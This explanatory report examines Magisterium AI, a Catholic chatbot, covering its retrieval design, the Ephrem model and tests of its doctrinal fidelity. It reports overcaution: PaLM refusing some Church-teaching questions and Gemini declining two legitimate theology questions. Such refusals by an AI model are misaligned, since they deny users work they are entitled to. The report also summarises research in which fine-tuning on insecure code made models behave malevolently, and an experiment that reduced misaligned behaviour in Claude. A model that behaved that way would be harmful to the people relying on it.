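# Magisterium AI and the case for Catholic-aligned language models

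## What Magisterium AI is and how it produces an answer

Magisterium AI is a chatbot that answers questions about the Catholic faith. Its answers are written by a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce new text) and include references to the Church documents they draw on. The company Longbeard launched the service in July 2023. It is named after the magisterium, a word for both the teaching office of the Catholic Church, exercised by the pope and the bishops, and what they teach. The chatbot has no part in that office. Its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, said soon after the launch that its answers "are not always perfect" and that it does not replace the Church's authorities. The remark appears in Ang's *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025), a detailed outside study. Longbeard gave Ang, a scholar at a pontifical university in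 Rome, its investor presentation and user feedback for the study.

### Longbeard and the launch

Longbeard started in 2015 as a technology and design agency for Church bodies, including Vatican departments and archdioceses. Sanders, a Canadian, grew up Protestant and converted in college, according to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* (May 2026). He also worked in the Archdiocese of Toronto's Office of Spiritual Affairs, according to the archdiocese's *A Closer Look at Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

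He has given two accounts of where the idea came from. In *What is Catholic AI?*, a late 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he traced it to Catholics putting moral and theological questions to ChatGPT, which invented facts and did not show its sources. He told Indian Catholic Matters that the Pontifical Oriental Institute, a Roman school for the study of Eastern Christianity, had asked Longbeard to open its library to people who could not afford to travel to Rome. The accounts are broadly compatible, since the institute's request explains the library and the problems with ChatGPT explain why users can also put questions to a chat program.

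Longbeard meant the July 2023 launch as a wider test. Sanders gave an interview to a Catholic news outlet, the story spread, and the traffic brought the site down. OpenAI, whose model the chatbot then used, was rationing capacity. According to Sanders, a priest who advised the company contacted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the site was running again the next day. Longbeard then dropped its agency business to work on Catholic AI. The company is for-profit and had about 22 staff in late 2025.

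### Definitive and revisable teaching

Catholics do not owe every Church document the same response, and much of the later argument about this chatbot depends on the difference. Definitive teaching is what the Church declares must be held permanently. Ang describes three ways the Church arrives at it. A pope may define a doctrine *ex cathedra*, that is, with his full authority and for the whole Church. A general council of bishops may also define a doctrine. Finally, the bishops dispersed across the world, in agreement with one another and the pope, may teach that a point of faith or morals is to be held definitively. The Church regards teaching given in these ways as infallible, meaning protected from error.

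Most Church documents carry less weight. A papal letter or a ruling from the Vatican's doctrinal office is usually authoritative teaching that the Church could still revise. Under canon law, Catholics should give such teaching "a religious submission of the intellect and will", which is less than an act of faith. Its weight also varies with the kind of document, how often the Church repeats the point and how it words it. In 2018 Pope Francis rewrote the paragraph on the death penalty in the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, to call the practice "inadmissible". Some widespread ideas were never binding. Limbo, the supposed destination of infants who die without baptism, was a theological opinion.

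A Church document's type is a poor guide to its rank. The Second Vatican Council was one of the Church's most solemn occasions, yet its documents state no intention to define doctrines. Ang points out that a pope could in principle define a doctrine at a press conference on an aeroplane, if he met the other conditions. Software that sorted Church texts by type alone would therefore sometimes rank them wrongly.

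### From question to answer

Sanders calls Magisterium AI a compound AI system, a product that combines a language model with retrieval, special tools, fixed instructions and checks. Its central technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and the language model uses them to write its answer. A model working alone relies on its training and sometimes hallucinates, presenting a false or invented statement as fact. Retrieval gives the model passages from real documents, which the reader can also check.

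To illustrate the steps, suppose a woman writes, "My brother and I are Catholic, but he is marrying in a registry office on Saturday. Can I go?" She also asks for the day's Mass readings.

The software first searches the knowledge base, the collection of Church documents and scholarly works that Longbeard has assembled. The company's app-store text, reproduced in Similarweb's *Magisterium AI app analytics for March 1*, calls it a vector database. Such a database splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages close in meaning have similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and returns the nearest passages, commonly measuring nearness by the cosine of the angle between two lists. Because the wording doesn't have to match, a question that mentions a "registry office" can lead to the canon that requires Catholics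 to marry before an authorised minister and two witnesses, to the Catechism on marriage, and perhaps to a pope's address on family life.

Sanders had expected factual questions, but Forbes reported that within three weeks of the launch, users were asking about their own moral and personal troubles. The service's original documents set out principles but seldom applied them to people's lives. Longbeard considered shutting the service down, but kept it open because it reasoned that users would otherwise go back to ChatGPT. It then added papal homilies and general audiences, the popes' regular public talks, because popes had used them for centuries to turn doctrine into ten minutes of advice. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that these additions made "a huge difference".

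Search can miss relevant documents, so Longbeard has chosen core documents for the issues where a mistake would do the most damage. The software always gives these to the model, whatever the search returns. Specialized tools supply information the model cannot work out for itself. One finds the day's readings for the woman in the example, and another handles the Divine Office, the Church's daily cycle of prayer.

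The model then writes the answer, with references and links, using the question, the retrieved passages, the core documents, the readings and Longbeard's standing instructions. A good answer distinguishes between degrees of teaching. The Council of Trent defined marriage as a sacrament, so that teaching is definitive. The rule about the minister and witnesses is Church law, which the Church can amend. Whether a sister should attend is left to her judgement, since none of the retrieved passages settles it. The search doesn't help the model make these distinctions, because it measures how close passages are in meaning to the question.

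Over 4% of the feedback that Ang examined asked for the system to distinguish better among documents. In July 2023, when one user asked why women cannot be ordained, the chatbot answered with a medieval line attributed to Thomas Aquinas about women's "state of subjection". By May 2025, it answered the same question with modern Church documents. Ang proposes that the system weigh a text's date, its authority and the idiom of its period together, since any one of these alone misleads. For example, a newer text usually supersedes an older one, but Aquinas still outranks most of his successors. Excluding a document is also difficult. When Ang told the chatbot to leave out *Fiducia Supplicans*, a Vatican document on blessings, it kept citing the document, probably because naming a document in a question draws the search towards it.

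In late 2025, Longbeard was still working on the last step, a second model that would score every answer and flag doubtful ones for staff to investigate. Sanders called it a "super-judge". As he described it, the judge would not necessarily stop a bad answer from reaching the user. He also hoped to express Church teaching as formal rules and test answers against them, but Longbeard had not started that work. In the meantime, the company relied on its own test questions whenever it changed models, and on complaints from clergy and other expert users. Sanders acknowledged that the model could still go "off the rails" even with the core documents.

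### The borrowed language model

Other companies trained the language models behind Magisterium AI on general text, and Longbeard supplies Church documents when the system answers a question. The models therefore keep whatever tendencies their makers gave them. Much of the publicity describes this wrongly. Forbes and the Indian news site ThePrint both wrote of a chatbot trained on Church documents, and Longbeard's own LinkedIn page has called Magisterium AI "trained exclusively on authoritative Church documents". Not all of the documents are authoritative either, since the knowledge base includes works by theologians and philosophers.

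Longbeard has changed models several times, as Sanders recounted in The Cognitive Revolution. It started with OpenAI, then tried Google's PaLM, which refused to answer some questions about Church teaching, and gave it up. Sanders called Google's early models "unbelievably woke". Longbeard then used Anthropic's Claude before moving to Google's newer Gemini models, which did well on tests of hallucination and of finding a detail in a long text. By late 2025 it had switched to an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Sanders called the model "OSS", almost certainly OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the chip company Groq ran it for speed. He avoided Chinese open models because he worried about built-in censorship and bias, though the more practical problem in tests was that they switched to Chinese in the middle of English conversations.

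Which model the system uses today is less clear. In late May 2026 Forbes reported that it relied on "existing Gemini and GPT models". That could mean gpt-oss alongside Gemini, or a return to closed models. Sanders had said that he would switch "in a heartbeat" if another model did better on the company's tests. Longbeard plans to eventually replace these models with its own, Ephrem, due in 2027.

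### Scanning the libraries

Magisterium AI answers from documents, but many Catholic books exist only as paper copies in Rome, written in Latin. Longbeard is digitising such books at the Alexandria Digitization Hub in the city's historic centre. According to Catholic World Report's *Vatican and other Catholic libraries turn to AI and robotics* (2025), the project grew out of the Pontifical Oriental Institute's request to open up its library of 200,000 volumes. By October 2025 Longbeard was also digitising historic collections of the Pontifical Gregorian University and the Salesian Pontifical University. It planned to work with the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas, the Venerable English College and several religious orders. The Vatican Library has a separate programme and has been putting its manuscripts online since 2012.

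A robotic scanner at the hub turns and photographs up to 2,500 pages an hour. Vulgate, Longbeard's library software, extracts the text and lets users search, translate and summarise it. Sanders described finding a papal document on Thomas More that existed only in Latin and reading it in translation after Vulgate had processed it. Each institution decides whether to make its texts public. The digitised works can then go into Magisterium AI's knowledge base and Ephrem's training data. Staff choose some books in response to user feedback, looking for works on subjects where answers are thin, such as ancient Christianity.

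Press accounts of the hub don't include the number of volumes scanned, so its progress is hard to judge. They also describe no procedure for catching errors in the extracted or translated text. Timothy Janz of the Vatican Library told Catholic World Report that for manuscripts even 99.9% accuracy is "basically useless", because scholars value a manuscript for the single letter in which it differs from others. Sanders agreed that textual criticism needs human experts, but replied that a searchable text with a few mistakes still lets a researcher find the right manuscript among thousands.

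Both are right about their own case, but a chatbot differs from either. At 99.9% accuracy by character, a page of 2,000 characters would contain two errors, and scanning at full speed would produce about 5,000 errors an hour. Most would be harmless misspellings, but a missing "not" would matter a good deal, and someone reading a translated summary would have no reason to suspect it. Sanders' stated aim is to remove humans from the ingestion process entirely, which makes an automatic check on the text more important.

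### Documents, users and money

The knowledge base has grown roughly fiftyfold since launch. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* reported that in April 2024 the knowledge base held more than 5,700 magisterial documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. About seven in ten of these texts therefore came from the Church's teaching office.

| Date | Documents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (launch) | about 600 | The Cognitive Revolution |
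| September 2023 | 3,600 | Ang |
| April 2024 | more than 8,000 | USCCB |
| April 2025 | 26,323 | Ang |
| Late 2025 | more than 28,000 | The Cognitive Revolution |
| May 2026 | more than 32,000 | Forbes |

These item counts are only a rough guide to how much text the system can search, because an item may be a ten-minute homily or a thick book.

Usage figures for Magisterium AI vary widely depending on who is counted as a user. By Longbeard's own count, which Ang reproduces, 510,173 people had used the chatbot at least once between its launch and 28 April 2025. Only 25,973 had registered an account, and 353 of those paid for one. Users had sent about 2.06 million prompts, an average of four each, which suggests that many people tried it briefly and left. They came from 165 countries, though more than two-thirds used it in English. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers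 for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported in July of that year that the company claimed up to 100,000 monthly users. These figures exclude people who use the system through other products, such as the prayer app Hallow.

In spring 2025 the free plan allowed sixty ordinary questions a week and five in a slower reasoning mode. The Pro plan cost $3.99 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Sanders says that nobody should have to pay for access to the Church's patrimony, and that he set the price low to avoid excluding users in poorer countries. At that price 353 subscribers bring in about $1,400 a month, before any income from organisations or from developers who build on the system. In the long term, Longbeard wants to earn money by recommending publishers' books and videos alongside its answers, rather than relying on subscriptions. This would give it a commercial interest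 in what its users read next.

Magisterium AI has also raised money from outside investors. Pulse Augur's *Catholic AI chatbot startup Magisterium AI raises $3M*, a machine-written digest of the Forbes article, gives the amount as $3 million but does not name the investors. Longbeard has for many years sponsored Crux, a Catholic news site that reports on the company, as Crux disclosed in Shiner's *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (2026).

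## Sanders' case for a Catholic-aligned model, and the objections

Sanders thinks the Church will need more than a language model built by others and supplied with Church documents. He wants a Catholic-aligned model, one designed or trained to answer in accordance with Catholic teaching. He calls this aim fidelity, and told The Cognitive Revolution that it means making sure an AI system "properly represents what the church believes". His argument, made in talks and interviews from 2025 and 2026, begins with the habits of ordinary Catholics and ends with how engineers should train a model. A reader can accept the early steps without the later ones. Published critics have responded to parts of the argument, and objections below that are not attributed to a critic are editorial analysis.

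### Catholics already ask chatbots

Lily Abadal argued in a November 2025 essay that Catholics should hesitate to use tools such as Magisterium AI in catechesis, the Church's instruction in the faith. A day later Sanders (2025) replied in *In Defense of Catholic AI* that most people online are choosing between Magisterium AI and "a secular, relativist, and often anti-Catholic LLM", not between Magisterium AI and a talk with a priest. There are too few priests and trained catechists for everyone with a question, and human teachers get things wrong too. A year later he told Shiner that banning AI tools would only push people towards private accounts where the Church has no influence.

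People do seek spiritual guidance from AI. Barone's *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance, experts warn* describes a new report on people who ask it about grief, morality and the meaning of life. Sanders' description of the alternative to a Catholic-aligned model is less well supported. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that a university consortium found a bias in favour of Catholicism in nearly every general model it tested, though a model with that bias could still misstate Catholic doctrine.

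Even if Sanders is right about the alternative, his argument may support only a good search tool. A site that took a question in ordinary words and returned the relevant paragraphs of the Catechism would give people Church teaching without the risk of a model misstating it. It would also leave the thinking to the reader. Sanders himself listed the "slow loss of our own judgment" among the main risks of AI in *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026).

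He answers that catechesis consists of interpreting and explaining the Catechism, so pointing to it isn't enough. Early use supports his view, since many users wanted to know what the Church would say about their own lives, and a list of paragraphs doesn't tell them. But the documents cover these questions least, so the model has to add the most when answering them. The case for a chatbot is therefore strongest for plain explanation with references and weakest for personal advice, which, according to Forbes, is the use that led Sanders to start Ephrem.

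New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, a reply to Sanders' December 2025 lecture in London, doubts that any of this will bring people to the faith. Catholics have long produced their own newspapers, radio, television and websites, and over the same period churchgoing and baptisms fell in America and Europe. The Church grew in places where such media arrived last. The essay concedes that Catholic media may have slowed the decline, so the comparison can't show that they failed, but it is a fair warning against treating a large audience as evidence of influence. Sanders' own evidence of influence is anecdotal. He cites grateful emails and a Brazilian developer who first used the chatbot to challenge the faith and is now becoming Catholic and working for Longbeard.

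### Who controls the system

"Infrastructure always carries a worldview," Sanders told Shiner. He argues that whoever owns a system decides what it can and can't output, so a Church that has to hand on its faith intact should not run its teaching on systems it doesn't control. In the London lecture, Sanders described the alternative as a new feudalism, in which "digital serfs" give their data to a few corporations that sell it back to them as models and set the moral limits. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) reported his warning to European bishops that whoever shapes AI will shape "the anthropology of the next generation", meaning its idea of what a human being is.

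Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, agrees with Sanders' starting point. He told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI*, that technologies are "never neutral" because their developers leave a mark on them. Longbeard's trouble with PaLM's refusals and OpenAI's rationing also supports this view.

The premise also counts against Longbeard, a private, for-profit company with outside investors. Sanders said of it in London, "We want to be the infrastructure." Longbeard chooses the documents, the core texts for sensitive issues and the test questions. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, told a Vatican audience that every leading AI lab works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. The first he listed was the pressure to stay commercially viable, which a company as small as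 Longbeard also faces.

Sanders can point to Longbeard's religious mission, its promise not to charge for access to the Church's patrimony, and its work with bishops' conferences. These are reasons to trust the current management, but they don't give the Church control, and a later owner could drop all three. The Church would need a firmer safeguard to satisfy his own premise, such as ownership of the model, a right to inspect it, or an independent test of its answers. Sanders has proposed a Vatican-backed test.

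New Polity extends Sanders' premise that every design carries a worldview to the chatbot itself, which it argues invites people to converse with something that cannot converse. On this view, the main problem remains even if the chatbot's owner and content are Catholic.

### Why not adapt an existing model?

The Church could control a model without training a new one, by downloading an open-weight model and running it. Sanders wants to train one from scratch because an existing model already has its own values. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a general chatbot tries to work out what the user wants to hear, with several value systems "banging around" inside it. It may do well 99% of the time, he said, and then say something crazy that ends up on Twitter. The 99% was not a measured rate, but the worry is reasonable at scale, since 1% of the prompts that Magisterium AI's users had sent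 by April 2025 is about 20,000.

Longbeard first tried fine-tuning, which takes a finished model and trains it further on a smaller set of examples. Sanders said that this can give a model the right personality, but that in Longbeard's field it failed on unusual questions and "literally cut it off at the knees". The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had co-written research on a similar problem. Researchers fine-tuned models on insecure computer code or bad medical advice, and the models began to behave malevolently on unrelated subjects, with one answer expressing a wish to have Hitler over for dinner.

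This is weak support for the claim that only a new model will work. The models in Labenz's research learned from harmful examples, which Church documents are not. Sanders gave no details of Longbeard's models, data or scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was the method or how Longbeard applied it. Magisterium AI runs on models made by other developers, and Sanders said open models still had a lot of potential with the right tests and surrounding system.

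Labenz also brought up Databricks, a data company that had stopped offering businesses deeply customised models. Sanders replied that most businesses get comparable results from a leading general model and worry less about alignment. People who bring their troubles to a Catholic service, he said, have to be able to trust it. He also has a commercial motive. He said Longbeard would struggle to become profitable if it always relied on other companies' models, and that a small model of its own would cost less to run.

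### Ephrem as the test

Longbeard has to show with Ephrem that training from scratch works. Ephrem's second version, which Sanders described in late 2025, had 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage, normally uses vast amounts of internet text. Longbeard filters that text heavily, on the theory that a modest amount of well-chosen material can teach a model to reason. Sanders welcomes mathematics and code because anyone can verify the answers. He is wary of outside material from the humanities, where nobody can settle questions such as which of two poems is better, and wants to rely on the Catholic tradition alone in those subjects.

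Sanders called the process of training Ephrem messy. Catholic texts alone did not give the model enough skill in languages and reasoning, so Longbeard added outside data and accepted compromises, such as supporting perhaps six languages instead of twenty. In post-training, which shapes how a model responds, Longbeard tried to teach Ephrem to take the substance of its answers from the Catholic material and use the outside data only for skills such as understanding Korean. The team tests the model at each stage to see whether new data has damaged it.

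The outside data weakens the argument for training a model from scratch. Korean text contains its writers' opinions as well as grammar, and an ordinary language model stores both across the same parameters. Training can discourage the model from using those opinions, but developers who fine-tune someone else's model do much the same thing. Ephrem probably absorbs fewer competing values than a general model does, but it still absorbs some.

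Because Ephrem is small, families would also still rely on the big companies for their hardest questions. In the London lecture, Sanders said that when a question was beyond a home version's abilities, it would remove the user's name and location, send the question to a large model such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3, compare the reply with the digitised Catholic texts and flag any conflict. If the reply treated suffering as meaningless, for example, Ephrem would add that Catholics believe it can be redemptive. This requires a small model to catch a large one's mistakes, which is plausible for a bluntly utilitarian sentence but much harder when the value judgement is part of pages of medical or financial reasoning.

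The only published evidence of success is an internal score. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that Ephrem 2 did 50% better than the next comparable model on a fidelity benchmark that Longbeard wrote itself. That could mean 60 points against 40, or 9 against 6. He did not name the other model or say whether it could search Church documents. He also spoke of training the model to a specific set of test questions, which would inflate the score if they overlap with the benchmark's questions. A fairer trial would put Ephrem and a good model from another developer into the same retrieval system and have outsiders write the questions. Sanders planned a similar test, running the third version alongside the existing system on unusual questions.

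He hoped to finish training that third version by the end of 2025. By late May 2026, Forbes was reporting an expected launch in 2027, and no updated date had been published as of early December. The delay doesn't show that the third version failed, since training a model and launching a product are different milestones and Longbeard now describes Ephrem as a personal spiritual guide. But outsiders still have no model to test, about a year after Sanders called the work "very promising".

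### Subsidiarity and open models

Subsidiarity is the principle in Catholic social teaching that decisions should be made at the lowest competent level, as close as possible to the person or family. In London, Sanders imagined Ephrem running on a family's own computer, where no company could see the family's emails, health records and financial documents. On The Cognitive Revolution, he extended the argument to powerful AI in general. He said that people should not have to sign up with one of four companies, and that wide access to open models would prevent anyone from using AI for a dark purpose while everyone else was helpless.

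Labenz replied that parts of the open-source vision were "kind of scary at the moment". A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall them, and users can train away its safeguards. Sanders' own example of the danger was the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, who wants only to lash out, and open release would give people like him the model too. Wide access protects people when defence is about as easy as attack, but that isn't true everywhere. Making a pathogen, for example, may be far easier than protecting a population from it. A small model of Catholic thought adds little to that risk, but Sanders' argument covers much stronger models.

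Open models are also hard to reconcile with fidelity to Church teaching. If Longbeard publishes Ephrem's parameters, anyone can retrain the model to teach something else and present the result as Catholic. Sanders complains that careless Catholic apps have already hurt Longbeard's reputation. His remedy was to let other developers build on Longbeard's system through an online connection, which keeps Longbeard in control. The word "competent" in the definition of subsidiarity may reconcile the principle with central control, because the Church lets families manage their own calendars but has never let them decide doctrine. On that reading, subsidiarity is a good argument for keeping private data at home but has little bearing on who should train the model.

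### Writing doctrine as formal rules

Sanders calls the Church's texts "radically consistent", from the Didache, a first-century Christian manual, to the writings of Benedict XVI. He concludes from this that consistent text can train a capable small model cheaply, and that engineers could write Church teaching as formal rules for checking answers.

Some Catholic teaching could be written as logical rules for a program to check. Under canon law, for example, only a baptised man can validly receive ordination. The rule would be that if *x* is validly ordained, then *x* is baptised and *x* is male. A program could pick out the claims in an answer and reject an answer that described a woman as a validly ordained priest, because that claim contradicts the rule.

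Doctrine that has developed is harder to encode. Until Pope Francis replaced its paragraph on the death penalty in 2018, the Catechism allowed execution where nothing else would protect people. Rules drawn from both versions would contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the checker could approve anything. Someone first has to mark the older text as superseded. That is easy here because the paragraph was replaced, though Catholics still dispute whether Francis reversed the teaching or applied an old principle to new conditions.

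Slavery is a worse case, because a papal bull of 1452 allowed the king of Portugal to enslave non-Christians, while the Second Vatican Council listed slavery among the offences against human dignity. A commentary in TaxProf Blog's *Will the Pope Apologize to AI* (2026) holds that the Church got this "easy question wrong for centuries". A defender can answer that the bull was a political grant and never definitive teaching. That may be right, but someone would have to make that historical and theological judgement before writing the rules.

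Other questions have no settled answer to encode. Dominicans and Jesuits argued for years over how God's grace leaves the human will free, and in 1607 Pope Paul V let both keep their positions. Sanders says that Catholics do not agree on what consciousness is. Labenz asked Magisterium AI a new question, whether he should take a drug that would give him a thousand healthy years, and it answered no. Sanders says the Church accepts technology that restores someone to full humanity, such as a robotic arm, but is suspicious of merging with machines to become more capable. Under that distinction, it is unclear whether slowing old age counts as restoring or enhancing.

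Sanders holds that the revelation needed for salvation is complete but accepts that the Church's understanding keeps growing. A modest version of his idea could work if the rules covered only definitive teaching and people reviewed the answers that broke them. It would catch gross errors but would not help with most personal questions.

### Would single-faith models divide people further?

Some critics object to the goal itself. The Washington Post reported that some ethicists fear an AI platform for a single religion will fragment an already divided world. Neighbours who ask the same question could get answers built on different assumptions, and a family whose assistant screens every outside answer could grow used to hearing other views with a correction attached. Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future, brothers behind Acutis AI urge Catholics* describes a rival to Longbeard that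 two brothers designed to base its answers on Catholic teaching instead of mainstream systems' ethical frameworks. Any other faith or political movement could use the same techniques.

Sanders' design partly addresses this objection, because the home version of Ephrem would show the outside answer beside the Church's. He also says that some users are sceptics who would never set foot in a parish, and that the chatbot introduces them to an unfamiliar view. Relying on a few general chatbots carries the opposite risk, that everyone absorbs what he calls "the logic of the crowd". Fragmentation is still a prediction, and testing it would mean following users over time to see whether they lose contact with people and ideas outside their faith.

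### Shaping general models instead

Religious thinkers could instead try to improve the models that most people already use, which would reach far more people. Labenz noted in late 2025 that Catholics outnumbered ChatGPT users by nearly two to one. With about 1.4 billion Catholics, that implies at least 700 million ChatGPT users, compared with the 100,000 monthly users Longbeard claimed that summer.

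Anthropic, which makes Claude, has pursued this openly. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the talks will help it revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's intended values, and choose which behaviours to test. About fifteen Christian leaders visited its headquarters with Meghan Sullivan of Notre Dame, according to Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us*. OpenAI has taken part in similar talks, and the Associated Press reported that both companies joined religious leaders at a New York round table in spring 2026.

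At one of Anthropic's sessions, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests. Anthropic published no figures with this account and does not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause.

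This approach has the weakness Sanders identified in his point about infrastructure, since religious thinkers only advise the company, which makes the decisions. The ethicist Carissa Véliz, quoted in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, wondered whether it makes sense to try to work out if such executives mean what they say. The Church and a lab can also disagree on fundamentals. According to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), Olah was so alarmed by the Pope's position against AI consciousness that he considered pulling Anthropic out of the encyclical's launch. He took part in the end, but Anthropic still decides how Claude discusses AI consciousness.

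Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that such talks take the technology for granted, and says people should first ask whether they want to build these systems at all (Fauria, 2026, *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*). The same challenge applies to Longbeard. Sanders replied in London that rivalry between the United States and China rules out a pause, and in November 2026 he told Clarke (2026, *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*) that going ahead was "absolutely worth the risk".

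Sanders doesn't think the Church has to choose between the two approaches. He wants researchers to define human flourishing, develop tests for it and train general models on the result, because he finds that people agree more easily on what they need to flourish than on an ethical system. Anthropic says it is not aligning Claude with any one tradition's worldview. This leaves less need for Ephrem than Sanders' rhetoric suggests, because fidelity, as he defines it, means representing correctly what the Church believes, and a general model can do that without treating the belief as true. A Catholic-aligned model would still differ when someone asks for advice without mentioning religion, because it would start from Church teaching.

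## How faithful the answers are, compared with general chatbots

The Catholic news site The Pillar in 2023 and Ang in 2025 each ran a small test of Magisterium AI's fidelity by asking it questions and comparing the answers with Church teaching. Several larger studies from 2025 and 2026 tested general chatbots but not Magisterium AI. The results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes these systems make than of which system makes fewer.

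### Early claims

Magisterium AI's backers initially made strong claims about its accuracy. Sanders told The Pillar that the system "doesn't hallucinate (make stuff up)". Philip Larrey, a priest and philosopher who chaired its product advisory board, went further in Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* in August 2023. "It's never going to give you a wrong or false answer," he said. His reason was that the system used only official Church documents, which he considered a small and consistent body of text.

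That reasoning has a gap, because a model can give a false answer from true documents if the search misses the relevant document or the model misreads it. The premise is also no longer true. The knowledge base now includes works by theologians, and when Ang asked in May 2025 whether Catholics should watch the film *Conclave*, the answer came largely from web search results.

Sanders also made more modest statements in August 2023. He admitted that the answers were not always perfect, said they needed more "nuance", and claimed only that the system was less prone to hallucination than general ones. By late 2025 he accepted that the model could still go wrong.

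### The Pillar's contest

The Pillar ran its test in August 2023, when by its count the system drew on 456 documents. The editors asked the chatbot seven theology questions and four canon law questions. They put the same theology questions to Angela Franks, a seminary professor in Boston, and the same canon law questions to Timothy Olson, a canon lawyer and chancellor of the Diocese of Fargo. Each answer was supposed to be four or five sentences long. The experts had less than an hour to answer their questions, while the chatbot usually took a minute or two for each.

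Franks won the theology round by 6.0 to 1.5, and Olson won the canon law round by 4 to 0. The editors knew who had written each answer, admitted they were "probably pulling for the people here", and gave ties to the human. In theology they mostly criticised the chatbot for being vague or wordy. When asked whether dogs can go to heaven, it correctly answered that the Church has no definitive teaching, but the editors preferred Franks' shorter reply, "Sure, if God wants them to." The theology score is therefore weak evidence of how faithful the chatbot's answers are.

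The canon law answers are more useful because anyone can check them against the Code of Canon Law. One answer described vicarious power, which an official exercises in someone else's name, as if it always came from the pope. A vicar general, for example, exercises it in his bishop's name. Another answer listed a priest or deacon and two witnesses among the requirements for a valid marriage, without explaining that this rule binds Catholics. The Church recognises marriages between non-Catholics that don't follow it. The chatbot supplied three to five references with its answers, so having references did not mean an answer was right.

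### Can a woman be ordained a deacon?

The Pillar also asked whether a 40-year-old unmarried woman could become a deacon, a member of the clergy who ranks below a priest. The chatbot answered that she could if she met the Church's requirements, including a public commitment to celibacy. It added that the Code does not restrict permanent deacons by sex. But under canon 1024, only a baptised man can be validly ordained.

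The search probably missed Canon 1024 because it is a general rule about ordination that mentions neither deacons nor women. Another canon deals specifically with unmarried candidates for the permanent diaconate, so a search for passages close in meaning to the question would favour that one. The model then wrongly treated a rule missing from the retrieved passages as missing from the whole Code.

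Phyllis Zagano reported a different error in a later Religion News Service column, *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*. She served on a papal commission on women deacons and favours ordaining them. She asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches on the subject. It answered that the Church "definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons", citing two recent articles from an academic journal that she calls conservative. It also stated as fact that no woman had ever been sacramentally ordained a deacon, though historians disagree about this.

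Zagano is right to object to "definitively". Pope John Paul II's 1994 letter *Ordinatio Sacerdotalis* definitively rules out women priests but does not settle the question of deacons. In October 2024 a synod, a Vatican assembly made up mainly of bishops, left that question open. In December 2025 the Vatican published the findings of a commission led by Cardinal Giuseppe Petrocchi. The commission opposed admitting women to the diaconate as a grade of holy orders, but said it could not yet give a definitive judgement. A faithful answer would be that women cannot be ordained deacons under present law, that a Vatican commission has opposed changing this, and that the Church has not ruled definitively.

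The two mistakes need different remedies. Better search would have corrected the 2023 answer, and Longbeard could also add canon 1024 to the core documents the model always receives. The answer Zagano received stated the current rule correctly but overstated how settled it is. More documents would not necessarily fix that, since the journal articles are the kind of scholarly work Longbeard adds to fill gaps. The system has to avoid presenting a conclusion as definitive teaching just because a theologian argues for it.

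Zagano's column is a spot check by someone with a stake in the question, but it is not entirely critical. She thought the system presented Catholic teaching on COVID-19 vaccination and homosexuality plainly, and called it "a good start".

### Ang's comparison with other chatbots

In late January 2025, Ang compared Magisterium AI with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Truthly, an app for Catholics with its own chatbot, by asking them all the same three hard questions.

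One question was how to reconcile Pope Francis's 2024 remark that all religions are paths to God with two Church documents on the unique role of Christ and the Catholic Church. Ang thought Magisterium AI's answer was clearly better than ChatGPT's and praised it for considering the context of the remark. Truthly's answer was similar in tone but cast baseless doubt on whether Francis had made the remark. Gemini declined to answer.

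Gemini also declined to answer a question about the death penalty, which Thomas Aquinas defended and the Catechism now rejects. The other three answered about equally well, though Magisterium AI's answer was better organised and more complete.

The most obscure question concerned papal bulls issued between 1400 and 1489 that allowed certain abbots to ordain monks. The abbots were priests, and canon law reserves ordination to bishops. ChatGPT answered that an ordination by such an abbot would be invalid, although the Church has never declared ordinations under those bulls invalid. Magisterium AI treated the bulls as exceptions made for the needs of monasteries. Ang found this plausible, but the system cited only the Code of Canon Law, which does not explain why medieval popes made the exceptions. Gemini did answer this question, about as well as Magisterium AI.

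The results favour Magisterium AI slightly, but three questions are too few to establish a general advantage. Ang judged the answers himself, knowing which system produced each one. Longbeard had given him confidential material for the study, and Sanders sat on a panel that commented on an earlier version. The models Ang tested are nearly two years old, and Magisterium AI has changed its underlying model since then.

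His questions also made the search easier than usual because they named or quoted the main texts. They mostly tested whether a model could reconcile documents he had already identified. The question about a woman deacon was a harder test of retrieval because the user did not mention the canon that answered it.

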